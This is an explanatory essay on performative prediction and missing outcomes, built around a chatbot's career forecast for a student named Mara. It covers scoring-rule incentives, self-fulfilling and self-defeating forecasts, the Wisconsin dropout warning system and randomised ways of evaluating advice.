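Doctors who predict recovery from serious brain conditions face a similar problem, because stopping treatment can make it impossible to see whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores a model against the observed outcome for patients whose outcome is certain, and compares it with experts' guesses only for the rest. Keeping the two results separate seems the better practice, because readers can see how much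 of a model's apparent success comes from agreeing with doctors.

A chatbot company could try this, since it has the conversations and could show them to mathematicians with users' permission. But the mathematicians would also be judging people's prospects, and simple formulas usually match or beat judgements of that kind. If they agreed with the chatbot about Mara, that would be somewhat reassuring, but they and the chatbot might all be reacting to the same unimpressive first-year marks.

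### A known total

Sometimes people know the overall rate even though they can't see every outcome. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied 54,746 women aged 45 or younger in UK Biobank, a large health database. Over ten years, 51% of them had a mammogram, and 3% of those who had one were diagnosed with breast cancer. With no further information, the rate among all women in the study could be anywhere from 1.5% to 50.5%.

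But cancer statistics put the overall rate at about 2%, which replaces a 49-point range with a single estimate. The women who had a mammogram account for 0.51 × 3%, or about 1.5 percentage points. The remaining 0.5 points must come from the 49% who had none, so their rate is about 1%.

To estimate the risk of individual women, Balachandar and colleagues built a model with two linked parts:

risk score = effect of recorded facts + effect of unrecorded facts

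tendency to get tested = (α × risk score) + other effects of recorded facts

The number α measures how strongly a patient's risk influences the decision to test her. Unrecorded facts, such as how ill she looks to her doctor, affect both the risk and the decision. One version of this model is equivalent to the selection model that the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s. Without extra information, Heckman's model depends heavily on assumptions about how the data are distributed, such as that the unrecorded facts follow a bell curve.

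Balachandar and colleagues add two constraints. The prevalence constraint fixes the overall rate, as in the calculation above. The expertise constraint is the assumption that at least one recorded fact affects testing only through its effect on risk. In their example, a taller woman should be no more likely to get a test than a shorter woman with the same risk of cancer. In simulations with 200 artificial datasets, both constraints generally made the estimates more precise and accurate. The researchers generated those datasets from the model they were testing, so the simulations don't show what happens when the model is wrong. For the real patients, they report that the estimated risks predicted diagnoses.

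Mara's chatbot could hardly meet either condition. Women can have cancer without being tested, and many of them are eventually diagnosed, so the statistics can include them. Statistics on mathematicians count only people who tried, and no agency knows how many second-year students would succeed if they all tried. The expertise constraint applies when informed people allocate tests mostly according to risk, but students with excellent prospects may leave mathematics because they are short of money, a friend is leaving or a chatbot sounded certain.

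### Estimating a test's value from the people it let in

Psychologists who study hiring have worked with missing outcomes for much of the last century. An employer who hires only people with high test scores sees little variation in scores among the staff, so the correlation between scores and job performance is lower than it would be among all applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction. A standard correction is

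corrected correlation = Ur / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and U is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. If scores follow a bell curve and the employer hires the top half, U is about 1.66. A correlation of 0.25 among those hired then becomes 0.39.

The formula assumes that scores and performance have the same straight-line relationship, with the same scatter around the line, among people who scored too low to be hired as among those who were hired, but nobody has watched the rejected people do the job. The correction also requires the right value of U, which has turned out to matter a great deal.

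Many studies give a new test to employees whom the company chose in some other way. Suppose the company hired the top half of applicants by interview, and interview scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the test. Hiring by interview reduces the standard deviation of test scores by only about 3%, so U is about 1.03. Using 1.66 for such a study would greatly overestimate the test's value.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that researchers had been making this kind of mistake for decades. They recommended correcting for range restriction only when there is a sound basis for it. Largely as a result, their estimate for tests of general mental ability was 0.31, compared with the 0.51 that textbooks had quoted since the 1990s. Structured interviews, in which all candidates answer the same questions, had the highest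 estimate, 0.42. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) objected that range restriction among existing employees can be large enough to matter, so leaving it uncorrected makes good tests look weak. For example, employees may have passed several rounds of selection, and the worst performers may have left. To resolve this for a particular test, researchers would need the original applicants' scores, which many companies never kept.

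A chatbot company could calculate U, because it can store the forecasts it gave to everyone, including people who then gave up. But the simple formula assumes that people decide whether to try based only on the forecast, and they don't. And a corrected correlation measures only how closely forecasts and results go together, so it can't show whether "90%" should have been "63%". No correlation can be calculated for the 1,000 people who all received the same forecast.

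### Forecasts that nobody heard

The lender in D'Amour's example could check its model's refusals because no applicant had ever seen them. A chatbot's developers could do something similar by giving it the files of students who graduated twenty years ago, with everything after the second year removed. The chatbot would forecast each student's outcome, and the department would look up what happened. The chatbot can't have discouraged any of these students, so none of their outcomes would be missing because of its advice.

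Other people still influence which students try. Suppose that only 20 of the 200 students in such a year group tried to become research mathematicians, and 6 succeeded. A teacher, a parent or a lack of money may have discouraged the other 180. If all 200 had tried, the success rate could have been anything from 3% to 93%. The 3% base rate in Mara's department is therefore the share of students who became mathematicians, and only the lowest possible value for the share who could have.

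## Judgements that bring about what they predict

A discouraging forecast can't be checked against the outcome if the student leaves mathematics, and it may have influenced the outcome if she stays. Besides leading Mara to skip the hard seminar, the forecast could reduce the help she gets, because her tutor might offer his spare hour to someone else if she tells him about it. If she then never gets a post, her failure will look like support for the forecast, and nothing in the chatbot's record will show that the forecast contributed to it.

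In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton describes a sound bank that fails because of a rumour that it is about to fail. The depositors all want their money at once, and no bank keeps enough cash for that. He also describes a student who is so sure of failing an exam that he worries instead of studying, and then fails. Merton used the term for beliefs that are false at first and come true because people act on them. He warned that whoever made the prediction would then cite the result as proof that they had been right all along. Forecasts stated as probabilities need a slightly wider definition, because a person may have been likely to fail anyway, and the forecast may only have made failure likelier.

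The economist Oskar Morgenstern had the same worry in 1928. He doubted that anyone could publish a correct economic forecast, since people would react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered in 1954 that a forecaster who knows how people will react can often allow for the reaction and still be right. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) names both works as forerunners of today's research.

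Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning with *Performative Prediction* (2020). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language. Saying "I apologise" performs an act rather than describing one, and a prediction can also change the world it describes. For example, if a bank's model predicts that a customer will probably default, the bank may charge her more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. The bank can retrain the model on the new data, but the new model's predictions will change the data again.

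A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its own use produced would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error of all available models when each is tested on the data its own use would produce. Stability is easier to check because it concerns only the model in use. Showing that a model is optimal requires knowing how people would have reacted to all the untried models.

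### Forecasts with two right answers

Most of this research is about whole populations, but the idea also applies to one person. Researchers call the individual case "outcome performativity", according to Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. It can be written as

q = f(x, p)

Here x stands for the facts about Mara, p is the chance of success the chatbot gives her, and q is her real chance once she has heard p. The forecast is accurate if q equals p. When forecasts don't affect her chance, q depends only on x, so exactly one forecast is accurate. When they do, there may be several accurate forecasts.

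Suppose Mara skips the seminar if a chatbot puts her chance of success below 50%, and her chance is then 20%. If the chatbot tells her 50% or more, she takes the seminar and her chance is 60%. The chatbot would be exactly right if it told her either 20% or 60%. It would be wrong if it told her 30%, because she would skip the seminar and have a 20% chance.

An accurate forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), where lower is better. That gives 0.16 for "20%" and 0.24 for "60%", so a chatbot trained to get the best score would discourage her. Even the "10%" that the chatbot gave her would score better than the accurate and encouraging "60%". Her chance would be 20%, so the forecast would be 10 points too low, but its expected score would be 0.17.

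The Brier score gives a better expected score to whichever accurate forecast is further from 50%, because outcomes are easier to predict when their probability is close to 0% or 100%. If the seminar raised Mara's chance to 90%, the encouraging forecast would have the better expected score, 0.09. But in careers where few people succeed, the encouraging forecast is usually nearer 50%. If two accurate forecasts are 3% and 10%, for example, the 3% forecast has the better expected score, 0.029 against 0.090.

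*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem in general. In its example, a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Given how readers are assumed to react, a published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate. The Brier score rates 10% and 90% equally and 60% worse, although the difference between 10% and 90% matters to the bank's customers.

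There may also be no accurate forecast. Suppose a forecast below 50% makes Mara work harder, which gives her a 60% chance, while a forecast of 50% or more makes her complacent, which gives her a 20% chance. Then any figure the chatbot tells her will be wrong. This happens only because her chance drops suddenly when the forecast reaches 50%. If her chance changed gradually with the forecast, at least one forecast would be accurate.

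### Scores that reward a wrong forecast

Even when only one forecast is accurate, a forecaster can often get a better score with an inaccurate one. Suppose the only accurate forecast for Mara is 40%, and every 10-point increase in the forecast raises her real chance by 5 points. The accurate forecast has an expected score of 0.24, where lower is better. If the forecaster tells her "0%", her real chance falls to 20% and the expected score is 0.20, the best he can get.

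The distortion is smaller when the forecast has less influence. Let a be the accurate forecast and s the number of points by which her chance changes for each point in the forecast. If s is below 0.5, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is

a − s(1 − 2a) / (2(1 − 2s))

or 0% if this comes out negative. With a = 40% and s = 0.25, the best-scoring forecast is 35%, and Mara's real chance after hearing it is about 39%.

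A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every such rule, some reactions to forecasts make an inaccurate forecast score best. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reactions vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate. In their simulations, which used simple invented reactions, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. The theory of proper scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

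For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can be designed so that the best-scoring forecast is arbitrarily close to accurate, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the rule has to punish errors vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with it might learn little about the probabilities where errors are barely penalised. When several forecasts would be accurate, the model would also still tend to give either the highest or the lowest. With three or more possible outcomes, such as a permanent post, a teaching job and leaving the field, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast is this close to accurate. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and proposes a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model where users can audit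 the expert.

A developer can remove the incentive by changing the training procedure instead of the rule. The procedure treats the students' success rate as fixed while it adjusts the forecast, and then repeats this with new students. Suppose the chatbot tells a first group of students like Mara "10%" and 20% of them succeed. The developer retrains it to say "20%", which is accurate for the next group, so further retraining doesn't change the forecast. If the chatbot had started at 55%, it would have settled at 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues think this procedure is safer, because the system doesn't choose between accurate forecasts to improve its score. But the students' prospects then depend on the chatbot's first forecast.

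Calibration doesn't help to choose between the two either. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each student's chance becomes whatever the chatbot says. Telling everyone "50%" would then be perfectly calibrated and have an expected Brier score of 0.25, the worst an accurate forecast can get. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a model can pass very demanding calibration tests on the outcomes it influences and still have the largest error of all the models compared. The students would presumably prefer to hear "90%", but neither calibration nor the Brier score measures how many of them succeed.

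### Models that do harm and look better for it

A forecast can also affect people who never hear it, if someone else uses it to decide who gets help. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) provides the standard analysis, which comes from medicine. In its hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer because of the side effects. It uses a model to predict who will survive for six months, and keeps the treatment for those with the best forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, and the model then separates survivors from non-survivors even better than before.

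The same thing could happen in Mara's department. Suppose it has two groups of 100 students and gives all of them mentoring. In the first group 70 succeed, and in the second 50. A model trained on these results gives each student in the first group a 70% chance of success and each student in the second a 50% chance. To save money, the department keeps mentoring only for students with a forecast above 60%. The first group still has 70 successes, but the second, now without mentoring, has 20.

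Before the change, there were 120 successes and 80 failures, which gives 9,600 pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful student. The successful student had the higher forecast in 3,500 pairs, and the two had the same forecast in 4,600. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 5,800/9,600, or 0.60. After the change, there are 90 successes and 110 failures, which gives 9,900 pairs, of which 5,600 are in the right order and 3,700 are ties. The AUC is now 7,450/9,900, or 0.75. The share of students who succeed has fallen from 60% to 45%, but anyone who monitors only the AUC will conclude that the model is working better than expected.

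Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people use it, and harmful if some group does worse than before. They prove their results for a deliberately simple setting. Before the model is used, either everyone gets help or nobody does. The model then divides people by a single yes-or-no fact, and only those with a forecast above a cutoff get help. The mix of people stays the same, and success is neither certain nor impossible in either group.

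In that setting, if the help benefits both groups, the model is always self-fulfilling when the outcome it predicts is a good one, however accurate the model was to begin with. The model is also harmful if a group loses help that worked. Good results on old data therefore don't show that a model is safe to use.

A change in AUC can still be informative to someone who knows how people got help before. This table covers the cases in which outcomes change:

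| Who gets help now | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with good forecasts | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| People with good forecasts | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| People with poor forecasts | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| People with poor forecasts | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |

A calibration check would have revealed the harm in the mentoring example, because the model gave the second group a 50% chance of success and only 20% succeeded. But the developers might mistake this gap for an ordinary loss of accuracy and retrain the model. The new model would correctly predict failures that the old one had caused. It would give the second group a 20% chance, with perfect calibration and an AUC of 0.75.

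Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after people start to use it, its use has not changed any group's success rate. Each group's forecast stays the same and must equal the group's success rate both before and after, so the rate cannot have changed. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only where treatment makes no difference.

The result depends on the simple setting. In real data, many different people get the same forecast. If losing a mentor lowered the chances of half the students with a 50% forecast to 30%, and gave the other half enough free time to raise theirs to 70%, the average would still be 50%. The model would stay calibrated even though every student's chance had changed.

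Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions, but it could be useful for other decisions. People use an accurate rain forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella, even though the forecast doesn't change the weather. Mara could use an accurate forecast to decide whether to learn programming as a second skill, even if using it didn't affect her chance of a post.

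### How much expectations change results

These examples assume large effects. The most famous attempt to measure such an effect in people is *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968) by Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson. They gave an intelligence test to pupils at a Californian primary school and told the teachers that it could identify children who were about to make rapid progress. They then gave the teachers the names of about a fifth of the pupils, which they had picked at random.

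Eight months later, the named children had gained 12.2 IQ points on average and the others 8.4. Most of the difference came from the two youngest year groups. The named children gained 27.4 points in the youngest group, where the others gained 12.0, and 16.5 points in the next, where the others gained 7.0. In the four older groups, the named children had no reliable advantage.

The psychologist Robert Thorndike argued in a review that the test was unsuitable for such young children. One class had an average IQ of 31 on the reasoning part at the start, which would suggest severe disability, yet the children attended an ordinary school. Richard Snow later reported that the overall advantage disappeared when he left out five children with implausible results, including one whose score went from 17 to 110.

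Later experiments suggest that the effect is real but depends on how well the teacher already knows the pupil. In 1984 Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 such experiments and found that teachers' false expectations raised the IQ scores of pupils they had only just met. The expectations had almost no effect when teachers had known the pupils for more than about two weeks, presumably because those teachers trusted their own observations over a stranger's test.

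Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed more than three decades of this research in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2005). They concluded that self-fulfilling effects occur but are usually small, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 in standardised terms. At that size, raising a teacher's expectation by one standard deviation raises a pupil's results by a tenth to a fifth of a standard deviation. The effects also tend to fade over time instead of building up. Teachers' expectations predict pupils' results mainly because the expectations are accurate. But Jussim and Harber think that powerful effects may occur among pupils from stigmatised groups, so some children could be seriously harmed even though the average effect is small.

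Newer research supports the small average effect. *Teacher Expectations Matter* (2020), by Nicholas Papageorge, Seth Gershenson and Kyung Min Kang, uses a national survey in which two teachers each stated how far they expected the same American student to get in education. Using cases where the teachers disagreed, it estimates that raising an expectation by 10% raises the student's chance of completing college by up to 1.2%. If a teacher put a student's chance at 55% instead of 50%, a real chance of 50% might rise to 50.6%.

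At that level of influence, s in the earlier formula is about 0.12. If the accurate forecast for a student is 40%, the best-scoring forecast is negligibly lower, at about 38%. But if the accurate forecast is 10%, the best-scoring one is about 4%, and the student's real chance after hearing it is still about 9%. A forecaster can therefore score better by more than halving the forecast, even when the forecast has little effect on the student's chances.

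In some experiments, people heard judgements about themselves, which is closer to Mara's case. Bradley Turnwald and colleagues, in *Learning One's Genetic Risk Changes Physiology Independent of Actual Genetic Risk* (2019), tested 116 people for a gene related to exercise capacity, then told them at random that they had the favourable or the unfavourable version. The result they were given changed their endurance and how hard the exercise felt, in the direction it implied, and on some measures it had a larger effect than their actual gene. These effects appeared soon after people heard the result, so they don't show whether such a belief would last ten years.

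A high forecast may make people complacent, and discouraging news doesn't always lower performance. In a three-year experiment at a Spanish university, Ghazala Azmat and colleagues told randomly chosen students where they stood in the grade distribution. Most students had underestimated their position, so this was usually good news. They became more satisfied with their courses but passed fewer exams for a while, then caught up. Students who learned that they ranked lower than they had thought did slightly better, if anything.

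None of these studies makes it plausible that one forecast would typically cause a jump from 20% to 60%. Mara also has two years of evidence about how she copes with lectures and exams, which should make her harder to sway on those, much as teachers who already knew their pupils were harder to sway. But she has never done research, so she has no such evidence to weigh against a forecast about it. A single forecast could also have a larger effect if it led her to drop the one course where she would have met a supervisor.

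### Warnings meant to fail

Some institutions make forecasts hoping they will turn out wrong. Merton called a prediction that prevents its own fulfilment a suicidal prophecy. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital model that predicts which patients will soon have to return. The hospital offers those patients extra care, and if the care works, they don't come back. Rodemann and colleagues describe employment offices that use forecasts of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training.

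A model can look less accurate because people acted on its warning. Suppose a department has two groups of 100 students, none of whom has a mentor, with success rates of 60% and 20%. A model flags the second group as less likely to succeed, the department gives those students mentors, and their success rate rises to 50%. The overall success rate rises from 40% to 55%, but the model's AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.55. An administrator who judged the model by its AUC would abandon it even though it had helped students succeed.

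The best-studied example is the Dropout Early Warning System, which Wisconsin introduced in 2012. It uses more than 40 facts about each pupil aged roughly 10 to 14, including test scores and family income, to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. School staff see the estimate and a label of low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined almost a decade of the system's forecasts.

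The labels distinguish between groups fairly well. The AUC was 0.80 across about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk ones. Even in the high-risk group, most pupils graduated.

The effect of the labels themselves is harder to measure. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) models a prediction as having its own causal effect on an individual's outcome. But if everyone with the same facts gets the same prediction, nobody with those facts has a different prediction to allow a comparison. Wisconsin's cutoffs allow one because they gave different labels to pupils who were otherwise almost the same. A pupil with an estimated 75.4% chance of graduating typically got a high-risk label, while one with a 75.6% chance typically got a moderate-risk label.

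Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just on either side of the cutoffs, in districts that used the system at least once a year. Among the 1,888 pupils in the comparison of high with moderate risk, a high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). A moderate-risk label, compared with a low-risk one, raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The labels may have helped, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a little harm.

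The estimate combines all the label's effects, so extra tutoring could have hidden some damage from lowered expectations. It also applies only to pupils near the cutoffs, and those with much lower scores may have reacted differently. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin object that being called "high risk" doesn't motivate anyone to graduate. Their account is evidence of how the label feels, but not of how many pupils it affects.

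The system consistently underestimated pupils' chances. Among pupils who graduated at a rate of 80%, the typical score was about 35% for White pupils and about 60% for non-White pupils. Most of the gap between scores and graduation rates is probably ordinary error. Successful warnings would also raise graduation rates above the scores, but a gap of 20 to 45 points is much larger than any plausible effect of the labels near the cutoff. Because White pupils' scores were lower at the same real risk, a school that started with the lowest scores would have helped them first.

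Perdomo and colleagues suspect that schools lacked the guidance and resources to help the pupils they were warned about. They also question whether individual scores were necessary. Facts about a pupil's school and district predicted dropping out almost as well, and five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. They think helping struggling schools would have worked at least as well as selecting pupils one by one.

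Randomised trials of similar systems have had modest results. In one, researchers assigned about half of 73 schools to use a warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and the share of pupils with low marks had not. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) adds that the same trial reduced course failures. The effect was larger at Georgia State University, where warnings were part of an intensive advising programme. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that graduation rates rose by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial there. The trial tested the whole programme, so the advisers may have contributed more to the rise than the predictions did.

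The more a warning changes people's lives, the less we can learn from its record about how good the forecasts are. Rodemann and colleagues derive a mathematical version of this trade-off and illustrate it with German unemployment records. As an employment office assigns more people to job training because of its model, they can give only a weaker guarantee about the model's accuracy on new people. In their worst case, the people in the model's training data happen to fulfil its predictions while everyone else defies them.

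### What an adviser should say

If "20%" and "60%" are both accurate for Mara, evidence about her doesn't determine which one she should hear. An adviser who wants her to succeed can tell her "60%" without deceiving her. David Velleman's *Epistemic Freedom* (1989) makes a related point about people's beliefs about their own actions: when any of several beliefs would come true if you held it, the evidence doesn't require you to hold a particular one.

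The choice is harder when the most helpful forecast is false. Suppose Mara would have a 65% chance if she heard "90%", while the best accurate forecast would give her a 60% chance. The exaggeration adds 5 points, but she might rely on it when she turns down a good job. And if students learned that the chatbot exaggerates, they would stop believing its encouragement, even when it was justified. The mathematician W. K. Clifford argued in 1877 that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. On his view, neither the adviser nor Mara should believe the 90%, however useful it would be.

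Berislav Marušić disagrees when the belief is about one's own actions. In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), he discusses people who promise or resolve to do something difficult, such as giving up smoking, when they know that most people who try fail. If they believe only what the statistics support, they can't sincerely promise to succeed. Marušić argues that they may believe they will succeed, despite the evidence, if they have good reasons to do it and doing it is up to them. He thinks that treating your own future conduct as something to predict is a way of avoiding responsibility for it.

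Marušić's argument applies to only part of Mara's question. It lets her believe that she will go to the seminar and keep working after a bad month, because those things are up to her. It doesn't cover whether a department has a vacancy, which she can't control. It also doesn't apply to the chatbot, which can't decide on her behalf to persevere.

Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul take a more moderate position in *Grit* (2019). They accept that belief should respond to evidence, but argue that evidence rarely determines exactly when to change your mind, so reasonable people can differ on how many failures it takes to lower their expectations. A person with grit needs more evidence than a neutral observer before concluding that she will fail. If Mara gets stuck on her first two research problems, an observer might lower his estimate at once, while she might reasonably wait until the fifth. She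 is still responding to evidence, because enough failures would convince her.

Morton and Paul defend this policy because most difficult goals involve early setbacks, and someone who updated as quickly as an observer would often give up too soon. But grit is riskier for people with little money to fall back on. Mara works twenty hours a week in a shop, so five unsuccessful years would set her back further than they would a classmate with rich parents. Morton and Paul's *Believing in Others* (2018) asks whether friends and teachers should also be slow to give up on someone. A teacher who has committed himself to a student's project has some justification for this, but a chatbot that talks to millions of people has less, and they may be relying on it for an observer's view.

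Mara can decide to try without believing she will succeed, which gives defenders of Clifford's view a good reply to Marušić and to Morton and Paul. If a research career is worth enough to her, a 20% chance may justify five years of work, just as an investor may back a company that will probably fail. The case for optimistic belief then depends on how much the belief itself improves her chances, and in most of the studies of expectations the effect was small.

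An adviser can also give both figures, with the condition for each, instead of choosing between "20%" and "60%". "Your chance is about 20% if you avoid the hard seminar and about 60% if you take it" is accurate whichever the student does, and it tells her how she can improve her chance. To make this conditional prediction, the adviser needs evidence that the seminar itself makes the difference, not just that stronger students choose it.

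## Conditional predictions and randomised advice

The chatbot predicted only that Mara would probably fail as a mathematician. To choose between mathematics and economics, she needs predictions of both what is likely to happen if she tries to become a mathematician and what is likely to happen if she doesn't. A 40% chance of a doctoral place is worth more to someone who would otherwise keep working in a shop than to someone who already has an offer she likes.

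These are conditional predictions, which state what would happen if someone took a given action. Mara will take only one of the two paths, so only one prediction can be compared with an outcome. But splitting the forecast by action can help with a different problem, which is that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts.

### Forecasts that stay true whatever people do

Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij work out when it helps in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. They call an outcome forecast-invariant, given an action, if its probability depends on the action but not on the forecast:

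P(outcome | action, forecast) = P(outcome | action)

In their example, officials facing an epidemic order social distancing whenever a published forecast puts the chance of many infections above 50%, and distancing always works. No single figure can be accurate, because officials prevent the infections after a high forecast, but do nothing after a low one and many people are infected. A forecaster can instead predict many infections without distancing and few with it, which is true whatever the officials do. The UN's climate panel likewise predicts temperatures separately for several levels of pollution.

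Boeken and colleagues also prove that, if we know only which things affect which, we can only be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists when the forecast and the outcome have no connection left once the action is fixed. A forecast can fail this condition in two ways.

One way a forecast can change the success rate is by changing who acts. Suppose 50 of 100 students have savings and would each have a 60% chance of getting a doctoral place if they applied, while the other 50 have no savings and would each have a 20% chance. After an encouraging forecast, all 100 apply and 40% get a place. After a discouraging one, only those with savings apply, and 60% of them get a place. The success rate among applicants differs even though each student's own chance is the same. So "40% of students who apply get a place" is not forecast-invariant, but "if all of you applied, 40% would get a place"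 is. Mara needs a forecast-invariant statement, but ordinary records show only the success rate among students who chose to apply.

A forecast can also affect the outcome by changing how people act. Suppose Mara hears the chatbot's forecast and applies anyway, but sends three applications instead of ten and is too embarrassed to ask her best lecturer for a reference. Her chance of success might fall from 40% to 25%. Conditioning on whether she applies removes the forecast's effect on that choice, but not on how hard she tries.

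An adviser can also make the forecast conditional on the student's effort, as in "if you send ten applications and ask for that reference". The result allows for conditions with several parts, but each added part leaves fewer past students who meet the whole condition, so the reference class problem returns. Nobody records some of the things that matter, such as how confident the student sounds in an interview. For careers, a conditional forecast will usually weaken the feedback but not end it.

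### Lying about the path nobody takes

Only the path a person takes produces an outcome, so an adviser can misstate her chances on the other without being found out. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in 2010, and Boeken and colleagues adapt one of their examples. In Mara's case, she will apply in whichever subject her adviser gives the better chance of a place, and her real chances are 50% in mathematics and 25% in economics. If he reports both honestly, she applies in mathematics and his expected Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. If he says 20% for mathematics and 25% for economics, she applies in economics, so the false 20% is never tested and his accurate forecast for economics has an expected score of 0.19.

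Forecasters face the same temptation in decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) defines these as mechanisms for selecting one of several actions based on forecasts of their consequences. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market puts developer A's chance at 60% and developer B's at 80%, but an expert thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%. Because the market pays for improvements to a forecast, the expert can earn money only on A, and only if the manager hires A. He can therefore profit by pretending that B is incompetent so that the manager hires A.

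Their solution has two parts. The manager must give every action some chance of being chosen, and must divide each score by the chance that the chosen action had:

weighted score = ordinary score / probability of choosing that action

An action with a 10% chance of being chosen gets a weight of 10. It is chosen one time in ten and then counts ten times, so on average it counts once, like every other action. The expert can no longer gain by steering the choice, and he does best by being honest about all the options.

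Suppose students like Mara have a 60% chance of a doctoral place if they take the hard seminar and 20% if they don't. The department puts each student on the path with the better forecast 90% of the time and on the other path 10% of the time. An honest forecaster says 60% and 20%. A dishonest one says 10% and 20%, so that most students miss the seminar and fail predictably. These are their expected Brier scores:

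| | Honest (60%, 20%) | Dishonest (10%, 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| With weights | 0.40 | 0.65 |

Without weights, a forecaster can get a better score by lying, even though the department sometimes overrides the forecast. With weights, lying by 50 percentage points worsens the score by 0.25, the square of 0.5.

This method makes the score noisy. Most students add 0.18 or 0.40 to the honest forecaster's total, but about one in fifty misses the seminar by lottery, gets a place anyway, and adds 6.40. The standard deviation of the score is 0.86, compared with 0.38 if the department had tossed a fair coin for everyone and used weights of 2, so an equally reliable average takes about five times as many students. With a 1% chance and a weight of 100, the standard deviation is 2.9. Chen and colleagues show that the most the market could have to pay out grows without limit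 as the chance approaches zero. They also prove that the lottery is necessary, because if an action has no chance of being taken, no scoring method can make honesty about it the only best policy.

Boeken and colleagues describe two rewards that need no lottery. One pays the adviser according to how well the student does. If he gets a point when Mara gets a place, he will want her to apply in mathematics, where he can expect 0.50 points, and not in economics, where he can expect 0.25. He could still claim that her chances are 90% and 10%, so the payment includes a bonus for accuracy, which is too small to make the worse subject attractive. The other reward subtracts the part of the score that comes from luck. If n students hear the same forecast f and take the same path, and a share s of them succeed, the penalty is

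(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

On average this equals the squared gap between the forecast and the real success rate. An accurate forecast scores zero on average whether the outcome is easy or hard to predict, so the adviser gains nothing by steering students towards paths where they will predictably fail. But he can still lie about the path they don't take without penalty.

A chatbot company can't assign its users to careers, but a department can fill a few seats in a seminar by lottery and use the same weights to help measure success rates. In the earlier example, a chatbot was 90% sure that each of 1,000 people would fail. The 100 who tried had selected themselves, so their 10 successes were compatible with an overall success rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. If a lottery had chosen the 100, and all of them had tried, each would represent ten people, and the estimate for the whole group would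 be 10%, give or take about 6 percentage points.

### Hiding the forecast from half the students

Students mostly decide for themselves whether to apply, but researchers can randomise what advice they get. Suppose 400 students ask a chatbot about doctoral study, and it estimates that each has a 10% chance of getting a place if they apply. It shows the estimate to 200 of them, chosen at random. It records the estimate for the other 200 but gives them only general information about doctorates.

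| | Forecast shown | Forecast hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 200 | 200 |
| Applied | 40 | 100 |
| Got a place | 4 | 28 |

Of the students who saw the forecast, 40 applied and 4 succeeded, so the 10% forecast looks perfectly calibrated within that group alone. But the two groups were alike to begin with, so the forecast must have deterred about 60 students from applying, and the group won about 24 fewer places as a result. This implies that about 40% of the deterred students (24 out of 60) would have succeeded. The numbers are small, so the margin is about 17 points either way, but that still rules out 10%.

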